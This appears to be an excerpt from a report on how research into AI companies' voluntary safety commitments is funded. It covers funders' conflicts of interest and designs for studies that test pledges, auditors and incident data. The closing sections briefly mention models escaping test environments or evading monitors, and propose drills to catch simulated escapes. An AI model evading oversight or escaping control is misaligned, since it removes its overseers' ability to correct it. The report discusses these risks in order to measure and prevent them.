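The funder meant to keep the call open indefinitely. By October 2024 it had more applications than its staff could handle, and it raised its standards instead of closing the call. It closed the call in January 2026, explaining that it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps themselves. It expects to issue more calls on AI governance but has not decided when.

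Funding has meanwhile grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder approved one $10 million grant, for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

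Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, points out that finance has independent auditors and aviation has certification authorities, while AI until recently had nothing similar. The three invented researchers could apply if they wanted to start an audit organisation. If they only wanted to do a study, they would have to get a grantmaker's attention or wait for another call.

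The new approach gives the funder more influence over which questions researchers ask, because its staff increasingly decide what research is missing before anyone applies. Quick approval suits this subject because a study can go out of date within months. But fewer people now examine each grant, so a conflict of interest or a weak argument is easier to miss.

Several of its recent grants bear on company policy, audits or standards:

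- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received $615,000 for work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits, according to the grant list of Open Philanthropy. Such a proof would let a company show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, received $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025.
- Oxford University received $5,423,018 for its AI Governance Initiative.
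- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards among other subjects, received $11,510,081 over two years, as Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records.
- Redwood Research, a technical laboratory whose chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

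Only the smallest of these grants is specifically for audits. General support lets an organisation choose its own topics, which protects its independence, but then nobody can tell from the grant list how much the funder spends on studying self-governance.

### Other sources of money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a research fund, the AI Safety Fund, with several philanthropic donors in October 2023, and it has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

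In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most of the projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are technical, such as tests of what AI agents can do in a cyberattack. Better tests would help any auditor, but judging by their titles, none of the projects appears to study whether companies keep their promises. Two recipients, Apollo Research and SecureBio, also evaluate models for the companies behind the fund.

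The OpenAI Foundation could soon be a much bigger source of funding. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its programme on AI resilience, which prepares society for the risks of AI. He announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme and wanted independent institutions to evaluate the safety of models. OpenAI also lists stronger industry standards among the aims. The $130 million also has to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so evaluation will get only part of it.

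Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs a private fund for frontier AI. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the fund supported 18 organisations that worked to shape how frontier AI is developed and regulated, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview offers its report on these grants to people considering a gift of more than $100,000, so others cannot easily check whether the fund favours voluntary or binding rules.

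A small grant can affect standards. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, awarded $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 people who want to make AI test results comparable. The same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody has recorded the test conditions. The coalition built a common format for recording them, which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has adopted. The grant pays for a public dashboard of results.

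The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Several advisers evaluate the applications separately, and software combines their judgements into recommended amounts. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, so a study of how voluntary schemes fail might interest him more than a plan to improve one.

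Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which makes grants and funds its own AI Safety Index. The institute received its largest gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Elon Musk, whose AI company is among those the institute now grades, gave it $10 million for research in 2015.

Some European foundations focus on harms other than catastrophe. The European AI & Society Fund gave out €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals for grants on holding people to account for misusing AI, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. Three-quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations, which would probably ask different questions about a company's promises than researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe.

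### Ties to the companies

Several people behind these funds have invested in the companies their grantees study. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is a donor to the AI Safety Fund.

Longterm Wiki roughly estimates Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at 0.8 to 2.5 per cent, worth $3 billion to $9 billion at the company's January 2026 valuation. The site also records that he moved $500 million of the stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. He can no longer profit personally from that part, though a higher share price would still give the non-profit more to spend.

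Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to AI companies through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2017 he joined OpenAI's board as part of an agreement in which Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He later led the policy's February 2026 revision, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

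Before he moved to Anthropic, Karnofsky had disclosed a financial interest in both companies through his wife. He said he was open about this in meetings, and he believed that the policies he favoured would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. His role at Anthropic shows how few people have shaped both the safety frameworks and the research on them, though it does not show that the company influences the funder's grants, since he no longer works for the funder.

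Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for their donations. Berger also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

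Those donations could be very large. Transformer calculated in March 2026 that the giving pledges of Anthropic's co-founders were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time. Berger discussed an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion. But most of it might go to other causes, and donors can break pledges that are not legally binding.

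Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of frontier AI companies. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gets $12 million of its $20 million budget from people whose wealth is in one developer's shares. If the evaluator published a finding that halved the share price, and the donors halved their gifts in response, it would lose $6 million, or 30 per cent of its budget. Its managers could foresee this without anyone threatening them. A general fall in AI shares would also leave less money for outside checks, just when struggling companies might be cutting their own safety teams.

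### Do funders steer policy?

Since at least October 2023, critics have accused Open Philanthropy of steering policy. Politico reported that month that it was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics argued that the funding drew officials' attention to speculative catastrophes and could lead to licensing rules that favoured OpenAI and Anthropic.

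Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of this, because the funder turns down many proposals and may have judged the campaign ineffective. But outsiders cannot compare the campaign with the other proposals the funder rejected, so they cannot rule out the accusation.

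In its call for proposals, the funder said that it was non-partisan and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Some of its grantees publish criticism. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation in an article that disclosed Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation shows that a grantee can examine a frontier developer, but that developer was OpenAI. An equally damaging investigation of Anthropic would better test whether the funder's ties matter.

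Research can be biased without anyone giving orders. Researchers who share Anthropic employees' social circles and views on which dangers matter most may never think of a question that would embarrass the company, and a grantmaker with the same background may not notice the omission. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will find it hard to resist competition unless someone holds the whole industry accountable.

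### What safeguards can do

Some organisations refuse money from the companies they study. METR told Transformer that it takes none from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has generally been stricter. One of its large grants, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, in which several donors jointly fund ambitious projects (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does accept money from large developers. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and two other non-profits had no published policy on gifts from AI developers' employees.

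Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but its employees could become major donors to the reviewers, as Karnofsky has pointed out. A useful rule would also cover donations from employees and money that reaches reviewers through another funder.

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and someone else chooses the grants, which makes it harder for one donor to punish a recipient. An independent organization, the Meridian Institute, first administered the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the developers' own industry body, began managing the fund directly. Pooling still prevents any one company from dominating, but it now offers less protection to researchers whose findings would embarrass all the companies.

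Coefficient Giving has also set up funds that other large donors can join. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More donors would make it less dependent on one fortune, but the range of research may not widen if they all leave the choice of grants to the same staff.

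Publication rights address funders' pressure on researchers after the money has arrived. OpenAI promised $2 million in November 2026 to a network of scientists who study AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. A contract for research on safety frameworks could include the same terms and also forbid the funder from stopping payments over a result it dislikes.

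Under such terms, a funder can still choose a subject it is comfortable with. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company gave grants to 14 outside projects to test, challenge and build on its own published policy ideas. The recipients may disagree with those ideas, but the programme's themes are economic opportunity and the resilience of society rather than OpenAI's own conduct.

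Recusal, in which a person with a conflict takes no part in a decision, works well for a grantmaker whose spouse works at Anthropic, because a colleague can handle the grant, but poorly for a main donor who owns shares in the company, because the whole budget depends on that donor. A funder in this position could commit money several years in advance, publish its staff's and donors' holdings, and let outside reviewers choose the grants that concern companies in which they have holdings.

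Public money would avoid some of these ties. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms rather than leave it to the companies. Berger replies in effect that philanthropy has to come first, because government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. So far, public research funds have concentrated on technical questions and often relied on the same private donors. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI in partnership with Open Philanthropy. Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025.

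## Studies that could show whether self-governance works

The question of whether self-governance works is too broad for any single study, because a company can keep a promise that makes nobody safer, or keep a useful one only until it becomes expensive. Four narrower questions are easier to study.

| Question | Suitable studies | Data they need | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies do what they promised? | Scoring of commitments; tests of auditors | Public documents, internal records, documents with planted faults | Whether the promise was worth making |
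| Does keeping the promise reduce risk? | Incident databases; expert forecasts | Detailed incident reports; forecasts with and without the scheme | The true chance of a catastrophe that has never happened |
| Would companies comply when it costs them? | Interviews with staff; historical comparison | Accounts and dated records of decisions in which safety conflicted with profit | What a company would do under more pressure than it has yet faced |
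| Does the scheme help or hinder law? | Legal analysis; histories of particular bills | Statutes, court cases, successive drafts, lobbying records | What the legislature would have done without the scheme |

A useful check, which Coefficient Giving suggested in its call for proposals, is whether any of a study's most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A study of whether companies kept their promises passes if a bad result would lead a state to tighten its law, but not if the researcher would recommend the same law whatever the companies had done.

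### Scoring promises

Researchers who score companies on their promises should have at least two people give every score independently. If careful readers often disagree, a company's score depends partly on who read its documents.

In the 2025 study of the White House pledges by Wang and colleagues, two team members each gave all 480 scores separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Raw agreement overstates the scorers' reliability because they would sometimes agree by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for. If both scorers answered yes 53 per cent of the time, as in the final scores, they would agree on about 50 per cent by chance. Kappa would then be 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call that moderate, so a gap of one or two questions between companies means little.

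Scorers also need a rule for promises that do not apply to a company. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 per cent, but several companies passed only because they made no models that generate either. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 83.9 per cent.

Publishing the individual scores lets others catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits the results they report for each company.

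Agreement within an expert panel can be harder to check. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. The institute could publish the spread of grades without naming the reviewers. It also acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it, and only five of the nine answered its survey.

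Vague promises are hard to score in a compliance study. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' frameworks using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median. They also found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A compliance study should therefore report how many promises it could test and how many of those the company kept.

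Reviewers with access to private evidence can settle more questions, though not all of them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Even with unusual access, METR could not say for certain whether they had.

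### Testing the auditors

When an auditor reports no problems, either the company has none or the auditor missed them. Researchers can estimate how often auditors miss problems by planting some and counting how many the auditors find.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers plant 40 faults in a set of safety documents. One might be a test result that contradicts the summary, and another a safeguard that nobody tested. Auditors who do not know where the faults are find 30, so their detection rate is 75 per cent. With only 40 faults, chance could easily have affected the result, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 per cent. The researchers would need nearly 300 faults to narrow it to about five percentage points either side.

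The detection rate helps determine how large the penalty must be. In the earlier example, a company gained $200 million by skipping the $300 million safety measure, so the expected penalty had to reach $200 million. The chance of a penalty depends on the auditors' 75 per cent detection rate, but also on whether somebody examines the right documents and acts on the finding. If the industry body audits half of the relevant documents and upholds 80 per cent of the faults that auditors report, the chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 30 per cent.

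| Auditors' detection rate | Chance of a penalty | Smallest penalty that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (low end of the interval) | 24% | $833 million |
| 75% (estimate) | 30% | $667 million |
| 86% (high end) | 34% | $581 million |

A cautious body would set the penalty at $833 million, because a lower one would fail to deter if the auditors were worse than they seemed in the test. Better auditors alone could not solve the problem, because even perfect ones would leave the chance of a penalty at 40 per cent as long as the body examined only half of the documents.

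The interval assumes that each fault is a separate trial. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows why this may be wrong. Researchers planted flaws in models that predict how patients will fare, for instance by reversing the effect of age on the risk of death. A language model then looked for the flaws using only queries and the predictions they returned. It found most of them in all three runs. But each time it missed the same one, a reversed effect of a visual and spatial disorder, which a script written for the audit caught. Repeating an audit with the same method may therefore miss the same flaws each time, just as a firm of human auditors that never checks security logs would keep missing whatever only the logs reveal.

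A good test also includes documents without faults, because an auditor who objected to everything would find every planted fault. If the auditors in the invented test had raised 50 objections to find their 30 faults, 40 per cent of the objections would have been false alarms. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a trial with 30 artificial research documents, of which 10 had no faults and the other 20 contained a total of 43 planted faults.

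That trial failed because its answer key was not secret. The researchers had registered a digital fingerprint of the key so that others could later confirm that nobody had changed it. But a mistake in their file settings exposed the key itself, and anyone could also have reconstructed it from a public program. They withdrew the claim that the test was blind after an AI agent from a second company reviewed their work. In a test with money at stake, someone other than the auditor and the researchers should hold the key.

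It may be hard to find people who can plant realistic faults and are not themselves candidates for the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes more rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies, was written by a group that includes people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which evaluate frontier models. Planted faults also cannot show whether an auditor would notice that the company had withheld a document. To test that, a company could agree to withhold certain records while researchers counted how often auditors asked for them.

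### Six companies and no comparison group

Companies' scores may rise after they sign a pledge for reasons other than the pledge. Suppose researchers score the accord's six signatories before and after they signed, and all six improve. The simplest check is a sign test, which assumes that without the pledge each company would have been as likely to get worse as to improve. The chance that all six would improve is then (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. This one-sided probability, which counts only improvement, is about 1.6 per cent, well below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

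One company's outcome can determine whether the finding counts as significant. If only five of the six had improved, the chance of a result at least that good would be 7 in 64, or about 11 per cent. Scoring 20 models from the six companies would not provide 20 independent cases, because each company applies much the same policy to all its models.

A more serious problem is the assumption that each company has an even chance of improving without a pledge. If safety practices were improving across the industry and each company's chance were 80 per cent, all six would improve about 26 per cent of the time anyway. The companies also react to the same events. If the Hugging Face break-in pushed all six to improve, they would be closer to one observation than six. The timing makes this worse, because the accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect the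 next day.

Companies that did not sign can help separate these causes. Suppose the signatories' average score rises from 50 to 65 while that of four non-signatories rises from 40 to 50. The signatories gained 15 points and the others 10, so the pledge might account for the five-point difference. If all six signatories improved more than all four non-signatories, the result would also be harder to dismiss as luck, because only one of the 210 ways to pick six companies out of ten gives that split.

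This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the pledge. They might not have, because the companies chose whether to sign. Researchers studying the chemical industry's programme faced the same self-selection problem. Non-signatories may also copy the signatories, which would hide part of any effect the pledge had.

When companies join at different times, known as staggered adoption, researchers can also compare those that have joined with those that will join later. If each company improves soon after it joins, an event that affected them all is a less likely explanation. Companies joined the White House pledges in three waves. In Wang and colleagues' study, the first wave scored an average of 69 per cent and the second 44.6 per cent. But they scored each company only once, at the end of 2024, so they could not tell which had improved. They suspect that the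 first companies' existing business practices fitted the pledges better. The first two waves were also only two months apart, and the third consisted of Apple alone.

The accord's signatories all joined on the same day, but a future scheme could deliberately stagger when companies start. SAFA, for example, might not have enough inspectors to audit six members at once. If it drew lots to decide which two companies to begin auditing each quarter, those still waiting would serve as a randomly chosen comparison group. With only six companies, a small effect could still go undetected.

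### Whether kept promises reduce risk

Incident databases measure harm more directly than compliance scores do, but they record only what reaches them.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definitions. If four out of five incidents passed each filter, only 26 per cent would reach the database. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is more likely to get through than harm that security services keep quiet.

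A successful scheme can therefore appear to fail if it also increases reporting. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year and companies report half of them. If a new scheme cuts the number to 80 and leads companies to report 90 per cent, reported incidents would rise from 50 to 72, although the real number had fallen by a fifth.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) uses such data more cautiously. It examines who takes responsibility after AI causes harm. Its cases come from the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly English-language news reports. Because these cases are a biased sample, the paper combines several methods and makes no claims about AI incidents in general.

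Studying one incident in depth avoids the problem of counting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes this causal analysis from the search for patterns across many incidents, and describes both as at an early stage for AI. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used to find a cause. News-based databases do not contain these. With logs from the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, investigators could ask whether a control that the accord requires would have stopped the agents. But they would not learn how often the same control prevents other failures.

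Expert forecasts can cover dangers that have not yet happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers in between. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10 per cent. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They thought pragmatic measures would reduce the worst risks, but even with those measures they put the chance at 10 per cent or more for several.

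These opinions cover measures in general, including regulation, so they do not show the effect of voluntary rules. A more informative study would ask each expert for two forecasts, one assuming companies keep the accord and one assuming they ignore it. It would also ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as how many signatories will report a model getting out of its test environment in 2027. Researchers could then give more weight to the forecasters whose predictions were accurate, although skill at predicting small incidents may not carry over to catastrophes.

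### Whether companies comply when it is expensive

Most promises are easy to keep most of the time, so researchers can learn little from an average compliance score about the rare decisions that matter. They should look for moments when keeping a promise would have delayed a launch or lost a customer. For each one, they need to know when the company learned of the problem, what safeguard it had promised and what it did next. They should also record changes to the promise, because a study that counted only breaches of the current text would miss them. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

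Staff know about pressure that never appears in published documents. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that outsiders can get them to talk. In August and September 2025, its researchers interviewed people for 40 to 60 minutes each, including seven scientists at frontier companies and several who had left. They promised anonymity, recorded the interviews and sorted the answers by type of employer. The questions were about automated AI research and what limits it might need, but the same method would suit a study of compliance.

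Such a study should ask about particular decisions, with questions like "What happened the last time a test was late?", because researchers can compare the answers with dated records. A general question like "Does your company take safety seriously?" encourages people to answer out of loyalty or resentment. The people who agree to talk may be unusually unhappy or loyal, and most see only their own team's work. Protecting anonymity also limits what researchers can publish, because a detailed story from a team of five may identify the person who told it.

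AI pledges are too recent to have been through many difficult periods, but older industries have longer records. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how American nuclear operators came to regulate themselves after the Three Mile Island accident, and stresses the close link between their institute, INPO, and the industry's mutual insurer. It also considers whether AI companies share a similar collective risk to their reputation. A history like this can show how insurers and regulators discouraged companies from ignoring a private rule, but not that the same arrangement would work for companies racing to release new models.

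The choice of cases can decide the result. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this kind of work and finds that authors writing about government oversight tend to recommend adapting the models in their own case studies. A researcher who studies only INPO will probably come away more hopeful than one who studies only the chemical industry. Researchers would do better to set a rule for choosing cases in advance, such as including every American industry that founded a private safety body after a disaster, so that they don't leave out failures that have been forgotten.

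### Whether a scheme helps or hinders law

Legal analysis can show what existing law allows companies to do and what a new statute would change. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers how American antitrust law might treat safety cooperation that limits output, divides markets or shares information, and surveys reforms that could protect such cooperation. Legal analysis relies mainly on statutes, court decisions and official guidance, so it is one of the few designs that need nothing from the companies. It cannot show whether companies would cooperate once the law allowed them to.

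To find out whether companies' promises affect legislation, researchers have to follow particular bills. They could compare each draft with the companies' safety frameworks and lobbying, and interview the staff who wrote it. If a clause became weaker after a company offered a voluntary alternative, and the sponsor's staff confirmed that this was the reason, that would be evidence that the offer had delayed or weakened regulation. Promises can also strengthen legislation. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build the companies' frameworks into reporting requirements. A researcher could check whether the legal duty turned out stricter than the original promise or merely copied its vague wording.

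No comparison can fully show what would have happened without the national pledges. American states have different AI laws, but legislators in every state know about the pledges, so no state can serve as a control. Other countries differ from the United States in too many ways to serve as one.

### Obstacles, and what a funder can do about them

Much of the best evidence is confidential. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Researchers who receive such data become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A funder can pay for that security as part of a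 grant, or for one protected facility that several research teams share. It can also support joint studies like the one in early 2026, in which four developers shared their internal models' unedited reasoning with METR. A company that refuses to join such a study has to explain why its rivals could take part.

Companies can also block publication after the work is done. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to print a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see where evidence had been withheld, but not what it was. A funder can make this right a condition of the grant and require the company to sign before the research begins. The funder could also pay a referee acceptable to both sides to decide whether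 each redaction protects a real secret. The researchers should get the rest of their grant even if the company withdraws, so that they can publish an account of the withdrawal.

AI models change so quickly that a two-year study of one may describe a product that nobody uses any more. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the audit of a model before release a moving target, and adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about how to judge a medical trial. A funder could support a permanent team, rather than a single report, to repeat the same core questions every few months and update the technical tests. The funder could also ask companies to keep old models available to researchers, so that they can run new tests on both old and new versions. Otherwise, a change in the score might come from the new test rather than from anything the company did.

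The hardest obstacle is that catastrophes are rare, so more funding cannot produce the missing data. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that a hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a chance of about 11 per cent over a year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would then be about 89 per cent. If a scheme halved the hazard, that chance would rise only to about 94 per cent, so a year without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the scheme worked. Nobody has yet measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

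A funder can pay researchers to study events that are more common than catastrophes but might lead to one, such as models evading a monitor or staff ignoring an alarm. It can also fund drills in which a company has to detect and stop a model's simulated escape within a set time. Drills produce results every month rather than only after a disaster, and researchers can use them to compare companies. But drills cover only the dangers somebody thought to simulate, so a company that stops every simulated escape may still lose control of a model that behaves unexpectedly.
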